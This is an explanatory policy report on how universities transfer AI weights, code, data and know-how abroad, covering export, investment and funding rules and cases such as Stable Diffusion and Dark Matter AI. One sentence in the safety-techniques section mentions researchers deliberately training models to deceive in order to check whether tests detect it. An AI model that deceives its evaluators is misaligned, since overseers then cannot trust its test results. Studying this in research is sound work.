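# University Technology Transfer and the Spread of Sensitive AI Across Borders

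## How universities move technology to companies, and which laws apply

University technology transfer is the movement of inventions, software and expertise from academic research to companies and other organisations. In artificial intelligence, a transfer may include a patented method, code, a dataset or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Some recipients are abroad, and others later come under foreign ownership. Governments restrict some of these transfers because many AI methods are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Laws on exports, company takeovers and public grants each cover part of a transfer, but no single law covers all of it.

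### From disclosure to licence

Most research universities have a technology transfer office, which owns or manages inventions, signs licences and helps found companies. Suppose a machine learning group finds a way to train a language model with half the usual memory, and writes the code to do it. The office may not know the invention exists until the researchers file an invention disclosure, a form that records what they made, who contributed and who funded the work. HESA, the UK's Higher Education Statistics Agency, describes disclosure in its proposed survey guidance as the point at which academics bring an idea into a formal process that could lead to seeking protection for it.

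Staff then judge whether the method is new, whether anyone would pay for it, and how to protect it. A patent requires an application, costs money in every country where the university wants protection, and makes the method public, normally eighteen months after filing. Copyright covers the code from the moment someone writes it. Neither covers the group's unwritten knowledge of which settings failed and why, and other teams often can't make the method work without it.

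If an existing company wants the invention, the office negotiates a licence, a contract under which the university keeps ownership and the company may use the invention on stated terms in return for fees, royalties or shares. A company may instead sign an option, which reserves the right to take a licence later. If no existing company is suitable, the researchers may start a spinout, a company formed to exploit university research. The spinout usually holds a licence from the university, which often takes shares in it. Vanderbilt CTTC, the technology transfer office of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, handled 231 disclosures in its 2025 financial year, signed 89 licences and 15 options, and helped launch 16 startups.

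Companies and other bodies also pay universities to work on a problem before anything has been invented. The contract for this sponsored research often gives the sponsor first claim on the results. Most of it is counted in British statistics as contract research, which brings in more money than licensing. *Driving Growth* (2026), from Research England, the agency that funds research in English universities, puts large companies' spending on contract research at £510 million in 2023–24. English universities' total intellectual property income that year, including sales of spinout shares, was £277 million.

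### Who owns the invention, and who signs

Under the UK's Patents Act 1977, an employer owns the inventions that staff make in their normal duties if the work could reasonably have been expected to produce an invention. Copyright law does much the same for code. Students are not employees, so a doctoral student who writes training code generally owns it unless they have signed it over, which universities often require on funded projects. Research England's definition of a spinout allows for these different forms of ownership. It covers intellectual property that belongs to the university by law or contract, that staff have assigned to it, or that depended on significant university resources.

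In the US, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities keep inventions they make with federal money, subject to conditions on how they license them. SSTI's *Useful Stats*, a bulletin on innovation policy, describes a Government Accountability Office report that found universities mostly keep them. But the inventor owns the invention first, so the university needs a written assignment. While visiting a company's laboratory, a Stanford researcher signed a form that assigned the resulting inventions to the company. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that Bayh-Dole did not automatically give Stanford title, and Stanford lost its patent suit against Roche, which had acquired the company's rights.

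The Act covers only inventions that are or may be patentable. Ownership of the code and weights themselves depends on copyright, employment contracts and university policy.

The EU has no common rule on who owns university inventions. National law decides, and most member states now give ownership to the university. In 2002, Germany ended its "professor's privilege", under which academics personally owned their inventions. Sweden still has this privilege, so a professor there may be the one who signs the agreement with a company. The European Commission plans to issue guidance on commercialising publicly funded research by the end of 2026. ERA Portal Austria (2026) lists the guidance's topics as licensing, revenue sharing, university shareholdings and incentives for researchers.

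Where the university owns the invention, an authorised officer, usually in the technology transfer office, signs the licence. Some British universities license through a subsidiary, such as Oxford University Innovation or Cambridge Enterprise. A different office commonly signs sponsored research contracts, and a third handles export control. The person negotiating a licence may therefore not know what a sponsor's contract forbids. In its guidance *Research Security Regulations* (2025), COGR, an association of US research universities, advises technology transfer staff to have the export control office assess materials, data or software before transferring them, and to keep a copy of its decision in the licence file.

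### How much moves, and how much of it is AI

*Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026), a summary by AUTM, the US association of technology transfer professionals, counts 26,196 invention disclosures in 2024. The National Science Board (2026), using AUTM's survey, reports 7,813 new licences, 1,538 options and 962 startups for that year. Agarwal's *From Lab to Marketplace* reports that the number of startups rose to 1,095 in 2025.

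In Britain, by contrast, the number of new university spinouts fell from a peak of 202 in 2020–21 to 141 in 2024–25, when universities earned £299 million from intellectual property, according to Times Higher Education's *Slowdown in university spin-out creation ‘wake-up call’ for UK* (2026). For the rest of Europe, the best available figure comes from a private company. Dealroom's *European Spinout Report 2025* (2025) counts about 17,000 spinouts from European universities and research centres since 1990, including British ones.

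AI's share of university technology transfer is known only for British spinouts that have raised venture capital. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026) counts about 900 of these since 2010, of which 187, or roughly one in five, are in AI. The Academy's sectors overlap, so some of the 187 are also drug discovery or medical companies. Universities matter less to AI than to some neighbouring fields. Spinouts make up 17% of Britain's venture-backed AI startups, compared with 56% in quantum technology. The National Science Board breaks down US licences by company size, which does not show how many concern AI or how many go abroad.

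Spinouts often come under full or partial foreign ownership late in their development, through investment or sale. All ten buyers in the Royal Academy of Engineering's list of the largest spinout acquisitions of the past decade are foreign companies, including SoftBank of Japan, which bought the Bristol AI chip company Graphcore in 2024. The Chinese company Tencent has taken part in funding rounds worth £508 million since 2020. Quested reports that 86% of early-stage capital for European spinouts in the life sciences and research-heavy technology comes from within Europe, but nearly half of late-stage capital comes from outside it, mainly from the US. British universities told the National Centre for Universities and Business (NCUB, 2026) that many large companies that once would have licensed a technology early now prefer to let a spinout develop it and then buy the spinout.

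These figures undercount AI in particular. Software licences brought in about £11 million in 2023–24, or 5% of English universities' intellectual property income excluding share sales. Open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify code, bring in nothing, and AUTM's *FY2025 Case Studies* has universities report them separately. A group that posts its code and weights online may reach thousands of users abroad without adding to the income totals. The figures also miss staff who move to industry. NCUB describes informal exchange and the circulation of talent as "largely invisible" in the British data. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the US federal statistics office for science, warns that some transfers may never pass through the technology transfer office.

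### Three kinds of law

Export controls depend on the item, its destination and its user. Governments publish lists of goods, software and technology, and anyone who sends a listed item to certain countries needs a government export licence. This is separate from a technology licence, which is a contract between the university and a company. Export controls apply regardless of price or ownership. Emailing controlled code to a colleague abroad for free is an export, and under US law so is showing it to a foreign national in the US (a "deemed export").

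Investment screening depends on who gains control of, or influence over, a company. A foreign fund that buys into a spinout may need clearance even if the spinout transfers no technology. UK law also covers assets, including intellectual property, which allowed ministers to block a University of Manchester licence to a Chinese company in 2022.

Some funding rules apply to a university because it took public money for a project, others because of who the other party to a contract is. US universities must report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more from a single source in a calendar year, as COGR explains, and those with National Science Foundation grants must disclose support of $50,000 or more from entities linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Neither threshold depends on how sensitive the technology is.

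| Kind of law | What triggers it | Who decides in the US | Who decides in the UK | Who decides in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Item, destination, user | Commerce Department (State Department for arms) | Department for Business and Trade | National authorities, under an EU regulation |
| Investment screening | Control of a company or, in the UK, an asset | CFIUS and the president | Cabinet Office | National authorities, under an EU regulation |
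| Funding rules | Grant and partner | Funding agencies and Education Department | Funders such as UK Research and Innovation | European Commission and national funders |

A transfer can fall outside all three sets of rules. For example, a US university might develop the memory-saving method with money from a private foundation. Its technology transfer office then sells a company in Singapore a non-exclusive licence to the unpublished code, plus a week of the inventors' time, for $40,000. The export needs no government licence, because the method is on no control list and there is no sign of a military user. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has nothing to review, because the company buys no part of a US business. There is no federal grant, and the fee is far below the reporting threshold if this is the year's only deal with that company. Two years later, a Chinese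 firm could buy the Singapore company, including the code, without anyone having to notify a US authority.

A law might have applied if the facts had been slightly different. If the Singapore company had taken shares and a board seat in a US spinout, CFIUS might have had jurisdiction. If the university had known that the code was going to a weapons laboratory, a catch-all control could have applied. Such controls require an export licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use or user.

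### Is the pathway overlooked?

Gaps like this one contribute to a common complaint that governments monitor chips and company takeovers but not university technology transfer. The closest official statement of this complaint is a speech to university lawyers by Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the US Commerce Department. Axelrod (2022) warned that a university's controls on technology "may not be as robust" as a company's, even when the research is just as valuable, and said that his office had focused on physical goods for much of the previous forty years.

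His examples came from AI. The Chinese companies iFlytek and SenseTime, both now on the US Entity List of parties that face export restrictions, had past ties to US research universities. Another university had a US National Science Foundation grant to set up a deep learning laboratory with a company called CloudMinds. Publicly available sources later linked CloudMinds's products to China's military modernisation, and the university moved to end the partnership after officials warned it. These cases show that risky partners formed ties with US universities, but not that any particular technology leaked.

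The law treats AI chips and takeovers differently from university licences. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on advanced AI chips, with numerical performance thresholds, and it has revised them several times since. In the UK and much of the EU, some acquisitions cannot lawfully close until the government approves them, and in the US the parties to some deals must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing. Neither requirement applies to a university's licence merely because it concerns AI.

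But it would be fairer to call the pathway lightly regulated and badly measured than "overlooked". In the same speech, Axelrod announced that enforcement agents would be assigned to higher-risk universities that wanted them, with meetings at least once a quarter. By November 2025, COGR had a guide for technology transfer staff covering rules on disclosure, exports, data, foreign patents and investment, and it told them that awareness of research security was "no longer peripheral" to their work. Much of the remaining gap in regulation is deliberate. Most technology released in an academic setting falls outside US export rules, as Axelrod told the lawyers, because the government chose not to apply them to openly published research. Universities are also a less likely route for the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because companies train nearly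 all of those models. Universities are more likely to pass on methods and people who know how to use them.

### The order of the questions

Anyone deciding whether a transfer needs approval can save work by asking the questions in this order, because the early answers often settle the later ones.

1. What is moving? Weights, code, data and know-how can fall under different rules, and a single deal often includes several of them.
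2. By which route? A licence, a spinout, a research partnership and a change of job involve different signatories and different authorities.
3. Is the work public, or will the researchers publish it without restriction? If so, most export controls may fall away.
4. If not, is the item on a control list, or does the recipient or the intended use bring in a catch-all control?
5. Does anyone gain shares, influence or, under UK law, rights over an asset? The UK, the US and EU member states each need a separate check, and one deal can require clearance in several places.
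6. What do the funders require, who is the partner, and what must the contract say about onward transfer?
7. If the law allows the transfer, should the university make it? This is hardest for safety-relevant techniques, such as methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, because withholding them can also do harm.

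## Listing what is transferred: weights, code, data and know-how

Licences often put everything the recipient gets under one defined term, such as "the Licensed Technology". This simplifies drafting but hides differences that can decide whether a deal needs approval. An export control officer who saw the Singapore deal described only as a "software licence" would not know that it also included a week of the inventors' time, which may well be the more valuable part of the deal.

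The first step is therefore an inventory, with a separate entry for each kind of item.

| Item | How easily it copies | Can the university recall it? | Capability it gives the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | In minutes, over an office network | No | Everything the model can do, given matching code and enough chips |
| Training and inference code | In seconds | No | Inference code runs a finished model; training code helps make new ones |
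| Datasets | In seconds to days, depending on size | No | Little by itself, but rare data can support a skill that rivals can't build |
| Patents | The published text is free to read | It can end the permission, but the text stays public | A right to use the method, and a description of it |
| Unpublished methods | In a conversation or a few pages of notes | No | Savings in time and chips, mostly for a team that is already competent |
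| Skill of named people | Slowly, through working together | It can end their involvement, but not what they have taught | The ability to make the other items work, and to repair them |

### Weights

A file of weights is small for what it does. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, as engineers call the individual weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 GB:

70 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 140 × 10⁹ bytes

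The model's file is 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits, so a 1 Gbit/s connection can transfer it in about 19 minutes. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the file to 35 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Making the file takes far longer. Engineers estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

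A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations.

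Apertus, released in September 2025 by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a real university model with these dimensions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% above the estimate from the rule, which leaves out some of the arithmetic. The weights can be copied in 19 minutes, but the main training run that produced them took about 6 million hours of work by graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, with up to 4,096 running at once.

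They can also build on it. In 2026 the Swiss team trained the same model on another 2 trillion tokens, which taught it to handle images and sound. By the rule, this took about 13% of the original training compute.

The inventory should record the training compute of any weights in the deal, because several laws use it as a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). But training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out that developers now also gain capability from synthetic data, training on other models' output and later training stages, which the usual ways of counting compute often miss.

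Nobody can recall a file once it has been copied. The Swiss team requires people to accept a use policy before they download the newer model. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that this gives the team a record of who agreed and a way to send them updates. The policy does not let the team delete downloaded copies, and because the model's licence allows redistribution, a second-hand copy may leave no record. A university keeps real control only if it keeps the weights and runs the model for the recipient on its own computers. Even then, the recipient can save the model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

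### Code, data and patents

Inference code is rarely the sensitive part of a deal, because free software already runs most common model designs. Training code is scarcer, and companies that release a model's weights often withhold the code used to train it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models in 2025, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of them.

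Universities often release more than a model's weights. The Apertus team, for example, also published its training code, data preparation scripts, intermediate versions and tests. A recipient can therefore learn more about building models from a weaker university model than from a stronger company model released only as weights.

The significance of transferring a dataset depends on whether the recipient could assemble the same data. The Apertus team trained its model on openly available web text, and much of the work was filtering out personal information, toxic content and pages whose owners had opted out. By contrast, no one can download ten years of labelled hospital scans or sonar recordings. These may also belong partly to a hospital or a navy, in which case the university may have no right to pass them on.

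Transferring weights can also transfer data, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training text and repeat them word for word. If a group trained a model on confidential records, the inventory should list the records as well as the model, unless tests show that the model does not reproduce them.

Once a patent application is public, the patent adds little to what a recipient can do. Until then, the application belongs under unpublished methods, as do later improvements that the inventors have kept out of the patent.

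### Unpublished methods and people

The Apertus engineers had working code and one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, but their early runs were still erratic. A fault in the GPU driver flooded some processor cores with interruptions, and another in the operating system crashed whole machines. Mismatched versions of two pieces of networking software slowed everything down until someone noticed the mismatch. The engineers fixed several of these problems with help from the manufacturers, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls the support from HPE and Nvidia "instrumental" to the project's success.

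The Swiss team published its fixes, so the next group can read them. Most groups don't publish theirs, so only the people who were there know them. A company that asks for a week of the inventors' time is buying that knowledge.

Frontier companies guard this kind of knowledge closely. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

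A method's value depends on who receives it. A way to halve the memory needed for training could save a company with 100,000 chips a lot of money, but a firm with eight chips would gain more from a finished set of weights. The inventory should therefore record the recipient's own staff and computing resources.

An entry for a person should include their name, the number of days, and whether they will answer questions, teach a course or work directly on the recipient's systems. It should also list any confidential projects they have worked on for others, because a researcher who spent last year on a defence contract can't set that knowledge aside when advising a new sponsor.

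### How far universities lag in computing

Most academics could not train a frontier model, so their universities are unlikely to have frontier weights to transfer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing from cloud companies.

Rich universities have more computing power, though it is still limited. Harvard's main AI cluster has 1,144 GPUs, but its standard rules limit each user to 16 at once, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, is the most powerful academic supercomputer in the US. It opened to its first users in November 2026 with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to Yarbrough's *Horizon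 Opens to Early Users* (2026).

Company sites have far more computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. By its figures, the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The paper counts each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Horizon has about 10,000, less than 1% of Colossus 2's total.

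The gap is easier to picture using the 6 million GPU hours that went into Apertus. The times below assume that every GPU outside Horizon and Colossus 2 matches one H100 and that the work divides perfectly among the chips. Neither assumption is quite true, so the times indicate only rough scale.

| Who is training | Computing available | Time to repeat the Apertus run |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in the 2024 survey | 4 GPUs | 170 years |
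| One user of Harvard's cluster | 16 GPUs | 43 years |
| Harvard's whole cluster | 1,144 GPUs | 7 months |
| Horizon | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 25 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 5 hours |

The gap between company and public AI supercomputers has been widening. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubles about every two years. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they think the overall pattern is representative.

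Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", since a model can qualify by being highly cited.

Hardware does not explain all of this, however. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Horizon could perform that many operations in about a year at the efficiency of the Apertus run. backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any plan to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

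No single team will have Horizon to itself for a year, because it serves researchers in many fields across the country. Even a team that did would lack the unpublished methods that companies protect. So as of December 2026, a university that says it has trained a frontier model is almost certainly using the term loosely. But part of the obstacle is know-how, which a few people can take with them when they move.

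### How a university might still hold frontier weights

An AI company usually lets outside researchers query a model that runs on the company's computers, so the university never has the weights. Some projects need more access, for instance to study a model's internal workings, and a company may then supply the weights under a confidentiality agreement. The inventory should list those weights as the company's property. It should also list anything confidential that the researchers learned during the project, because they might otherwise pass it to a spinout without thinking.

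Britain's two national AI supercomputers are at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities have used them for 414 projects, but companies use them too, including start-ups backed by the government's venture fund. In the US, Georgia Tech (2026) has opened its Nexus supercomputer to researchers nationwide. A university that hosts such a machine may be storing someone else's weights, and its technology transfer office may not know.

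These machines will grow, though probably not fast enough to catch up. Britain plans to expand its programme twentyfold by 2030. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest company data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would grow twentyfold in two and a half years. According to the think tank interface, the EU has proposed "gigafactories" for training frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. That minimum is less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

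**Fine-tuned open-weight models** are the most common case. A group takes a model whose weights anyone can download and trains it a little further on the group's own data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like theirs still trail open-weight ones, so the strongest weights on a university's servers are likely to be someone else's.

Fine-tuning takes little compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, one 150,000th of the Apertus total. Many groups leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on file that may be less than a hundredth of the model's size. The inventory should list the original model, its licence and the adapter separately. Anyone can already get the original, but the university adds the adapter and the data used to train it, and these might turn a general model into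 one that designs proteins or finds flaws in software.

A spinout typically leaves the university with code, a licence and a few people. If it raises enough money, it can rent computing power the university never had. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019, and Stanford HAI credits it with three notable models in 2025. By then the weights belong to the company. An inventory taken by the university at the time of the licence would have listed only methods and people, so an assessment based on weights alone would have found no cause for concern.

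### Safety-relevant techniques

A safety-relevant technique is a method for making models behave as intended, understanding them, or testing them for dangerous abilities. The Apertus project used all three kinds. The team shaped the model's behaviour by training it to favour the better of two answers. To stop it from reciting its training text, they used the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions so that it never learns a whole passage exactly. They also studied the newer model's internal workings, a field called interpretability. Before each release, they manually tested whether the model would help with weapons and other dangerous requests.

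These techniques are mostly code and know-how because each is a procedure that someone applies to a model. The Goldfish objective changes a small part of a training program. Judging how many tokens to skip is harder, since skipping too few leaves the memorisation in place and skipping too many wastes training.

Tests depend on judgement even more. For one standard test of toxic output, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a tenth of the questions and replaced the program that marks the answers. This made the test faster, but its scores can no longer be compared directly with published ones. A recipient who got the test code without this explanation could easily misread the results.

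There are exceptions. The replacement marking program is itself a language model with 8 billion parameters, or about 16 GB of weights. A dataset of questions that test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may be the most sensitive item in the deal. Some researchers also deliberately train models to deceive, to find out whether their tests detect it, and the weights of those models should not be mistaken for an ordinary product.

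Most safety techniques need little computing compared with training a large model, so a legal threshold based on training compute will seldom apply to them. The inventory entry for a safety technique should name the model on which the researchers developed it. If that was a company's private model, the code and notes may reveal how the model works internally, and the company's confidentiality agreement may cover them.

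## Identifying the route: licences, spinouts, partnerships and people

Once the inventory is complete, the next step is to find out how each item will reach the recipient. The route determines who signs, who else hears about the transfer, and whether anyone can still stop it. The technology transfer office normally handles licences, but a professor's consultancy may bypass it, and nobody at the university signs anything when a former student takes a job abroad.

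One invention can also leave by several routes in turn. The method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion left a German university first as published code and weights, then through a project run on a company's computers, and finally with one of its inventors. Anyone who checked only for a licence between the university and the company would have missed most of these transfers.

### Licences and open releases

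Technology licensed to a foreign company crosses the border when someone uploads the files, or when an inventor first explains the method to a person abroad. A licence to a domestic company can have the same result if it allows sublicensing, because the company can then license the technology to a foreign one. The Manchester licence that ministers blocked would have gone directly to the Chinese company.

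An open licence involves no negotiation and no named recipient, as Stable Diffusion illustrates. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith traced the model's history in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has an image that fits the user's request. Björn Ommer's group at LMU Munich and Heidelberg, working with Patrick Esser of the company Runway, reduced the computation needed by running this process on a compressed version of the image instead of on every pixel. They published a paper on the method on 20 December 2021, and the group posted its code and trained weights on the public site GitHub a day later.

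From then on, a company in any country could use the method. The British company Stability AI went further and worked with the inventors. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, agreed to give Robin Rombach, a doctoral researcher in the group, and one colleague online access to computers the company rented from Amazon. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a cluster of 4,000 A100 GPUs and about a month of training.

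The university group had the method, and the company had the computing power that universities lack. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), Ommer credited the extra computing power and training examples with producing "one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms". By September 2022 the finished model was free to download and ran on an ordinary graphics card. Rombach was later a research scientist at Stability AI, then co-founded Black Forest Labs to develop image and video models in Europe, according to NEXT Conference's speaker profile *Robin Rombach*.

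It is hard to say where this transfer crossed a border. The researchers worked in Germany for a British company, on an American firm's machines. Getty dropped part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says it was "likely in the US". The judge did find that when people in Britain downloaded the weights Stability AI had offered, this counted as importation under copyright law. For Britain, the transfer was inward, since research from German universities gave a British company its best-known product.

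Few AI transfers are so well documented. Stability AI's technical expert testified that the paper and the GitHub files provided the structure and code for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and Getty did not challenge this. But the researchers intended their work to be public, so the case shows how far an open release can spread, not that anyone evaded a control.

### Spinouts and their later sale

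An overseas company that buys a whole spinout gets everything the spinout holds, including its code, its contracts with staff and any weights it has trained since leaving the university. The spinout normally keeps its university licence too, unless the university reserved a right to end it on a change of control. By the time of the sale, the university may have no say, or only a small shareholder's vote.

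The best-known early sale in AI was of a Canadian company to an American one. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image recognition system that was far more accurate than its rivals. They formed DNNresearch, a company with no products and no other staff, and sold it to Google in 2013 after an auction in which China's Baidu also bid. They had already published the method, so Google was paying mostly for the three people who knew best how to develop it.

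A foreign company can buy a university spinout without moving its research abroad. In 2014 Google bought two Oxford AI spinouts, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, but the research stayed in England. The founders joined DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and some kept part-time posts at the university.

The Royal Academy of Engineering found that foreign companies made all ten of the largest recent purchases of British spinouts. The buyers can now direct those spinouts and copy their files, but the finding doesn't show how many of the spinouts moved their research or worked on AI. Investment figures are harder to interpret. A fund with 3% of the shares and no board seat may learn little about the technology, while another with the same stake could have a contractual right to technical reports. Tencent's part in £508 million of funding rounds could therefore have given it a great deal of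 access or almost none.

A company can also move abroad without being sold. *CCP on the Quad* (2024), written by Republican staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party with the House education committee, describes a start-up that an AI professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) founded in Los Angeles in 2017. The professor drew on knowledge from a US National Science Foundation grant of about $500,000. By 2018 the company had its headquarters in China, under the name Dark Matter AI. It grew to more than 200 people, many of them UCLA students and professors. Chinese state-owned enterprises invested more than $60 million, and the company filed over 100 patents, including one on recognising the same pedestrian across images and video. The report describes no licence from UCLA, so the university's technology transfer office may have had no agreement to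 sign.

Patents make the route easier to trace in another of the committee's cases, which concerns hardware. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley, went on leave in 2018 and founded Berxel, a company in China that makes lasers for data centres and AI computing. The research team filed its first patents through the University of California in 2018 and 2019. From 2022 to 2024 its filings came from Berxel, which by then had taken money from 14 Chinese investors. The change shows that the rights to the team's new inventions went to Berxel, but not how much the company's lasers rely on the American work.

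### Sponsored research and joint institutes

A company that sponsors research gets a close view of the work, as well as any first claim on the results. It helps choose the question, reads progress reports and meets students it may later hire. Because AI moves so fast, seeing a result six months before publication may be worth more to the company than the patent.

The university may not know who the real sponsor is. In 2024, leaked documents showed that the Chinese company Huawei was the only funder of a prize for young researchers run by Optica, a US optics society. Optica had hidden this at Huawei's request. Huawei also had a role in choosing the winners, which the House committee believes gave it an early look at their projects. Optica later said it would return the money.

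A joint institute combines sponsored research with teaching, recruitment and licensing. Typically, a Chinese city provides the buildings and most of the money, a Chinese university provides the students, and an American university provides professors and often the degree. The professors teach and supervise research in China for part of the year, often at least eight weeks. Companies join an advisory board and bring projects. The institute can license any useful results locally.

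The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute, which opened in 2015, had all of these elements. Shenzhen committed $52 million in 2014 and had raised this to at least $220 million by 2018. The governing board had seven Chinese members and four from Berkeley. Huawei, Tencent and the drone maker DJI sat on the industrial advisory board. The committee found fourteen Berkeley academics who taught there while working on US federal grants worth more than $18.5 million, in fields that included AI and robotics. One of them, an AI specialist with US defence funding, also did research with Tencent's AI laboratory and with CloudMinds, the company Axelrod mentioned in the 2022 speech to university lawyers.

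Two of the institute's contracts come closest to an identifiable transfer. A subsidiary of Tsinghua Tongfang, a company whose other subsidiaries supply the Chinese military, signed a $19 million sponsored research agreement. The agreement gave the subsidiary "priority conversion" of the institute's intellectual property, which appears to mean first claim on commercial use. The institute's technology transfer office signed its first contract with Visbody, which uses deep learning to build 3D models of people's bodies. Visbody advertises a system for monitoring soldiers' health and sells it to China's armed police.

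The parties could have signed both contracts without exporting anything from the US, because the institute and both companies were already in China. If the companies received American know-how, it had probably arrived earlier, through a professor's teaching or supervision. A compliance check triggered only by a licence agreement would come too late to catch that transfer.

Berkeley's replies do not settle whether a transfer took place. Its vice chancellor for research, Katherine Yelick, said that Berkeley academics always shared their results openly and that the university knew of no exceptions in their work at the institute. But Swanson's *US research aided Chinese military technology, House Republicans say* (2024) reported that Berkeley was giving up its ownership partly because it could not see what researchers from other institutions were doing there. Without seeing that work, Berkeley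 cannot rule out a transfer. Radio Free Asia's *Specter of China hovers over US colleges* (2024) reported that the university has since introduced new procedures to monitor foreign collaborations.

Georgia Tech disputed the case against its institute more directly. It had run a joint graduate programme in Shenzhen with Tianjin University since 2014 and agreed in 2016 to set up an institute there. Chinese sources promised about $10 million, and Georgia Tech put in $28,000. The committee identified nine professors who taught at the institute between 2018 and 2024 and held more than 140 federal grants over their careers. At least 65 of those grants were active while they were teaching.

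Georgia Tech answered that the institute did no research and did not help transfer technology, and that no federal money went to China. Most of the committee's own evidence on the institute concerns courses, conferences and student internships, which fits the university's description of it as a teaching institution. Teaching can still build skill, but a signal processing course taught by a professor with an Air Force grant in that field may contain nothing beyond the standard textbooks. The committee did not compare what such professors taught with their funded research.

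Both universities left. The US Commerce Department put Tianjin University on the Entity List in 2020, and the Atlanta broadcaster WSB-TV reports that Georgia Tech then reviewed its work in China and cancelled a planned doctoral programme. Georgia Tech kept the institute for four more years, then in September 2024 called the partnership "no longer tenable" and announced its withdrawal about two weeks before the House report came out.

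### Consultancy and recruitment

Academics commonly advise companies or teach abroad for a few weeks a year. The contract is often with the professor personally, and the university may see only a line on an annual disclosure form. The professor doesn't have to send any files, because the client is paying for answers to questions.

One of the committee's cases shows how ordinary this can look. A professor at the University of Texas at Arlington, who works on control theory, neural networks and robotics, taught at least seven courses and workshops at Chinese institutions between 2015 and 2019. Chinese government programmes paid for some of them and US federal grants for others. For a year, the professor also hosted a visiting academic from Beihang University, which has close links to China's defence industry. They published together on subjects such as controlling drone swarms. Arlington interviewed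 the professor in 2019 and advised the professor to end the Chinese work. The university says the professor complied.

The Beihang visitor may have brought knowledge as well as taken it. A paper with two authors does not show who taught whom, and American universities host foreign researchers partly to learn from them.

Recruitment goes further, because the person takes everything they know and stays. The professor who founded Dark Matter AI had worked at UCLA since 2002 and received at least $30 million in US federal grants over three decades. The move to China was gradual:

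1. In 2004 the professor founded a research institute near Wuhan, which shared many students and visiting scholars with the UCLA laboratory.
2. In 2013 the professor became an overseas adviser to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
3. The start-up followed in 2017 and was in China within a year.
4. In 2020 the professor took leave from UCLA, moved to China full-time, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with state backing.
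5. The institute then recruited more than 30 scientists who had trained at leading US and British universities. Many had belonged to the professor's UCLA team.

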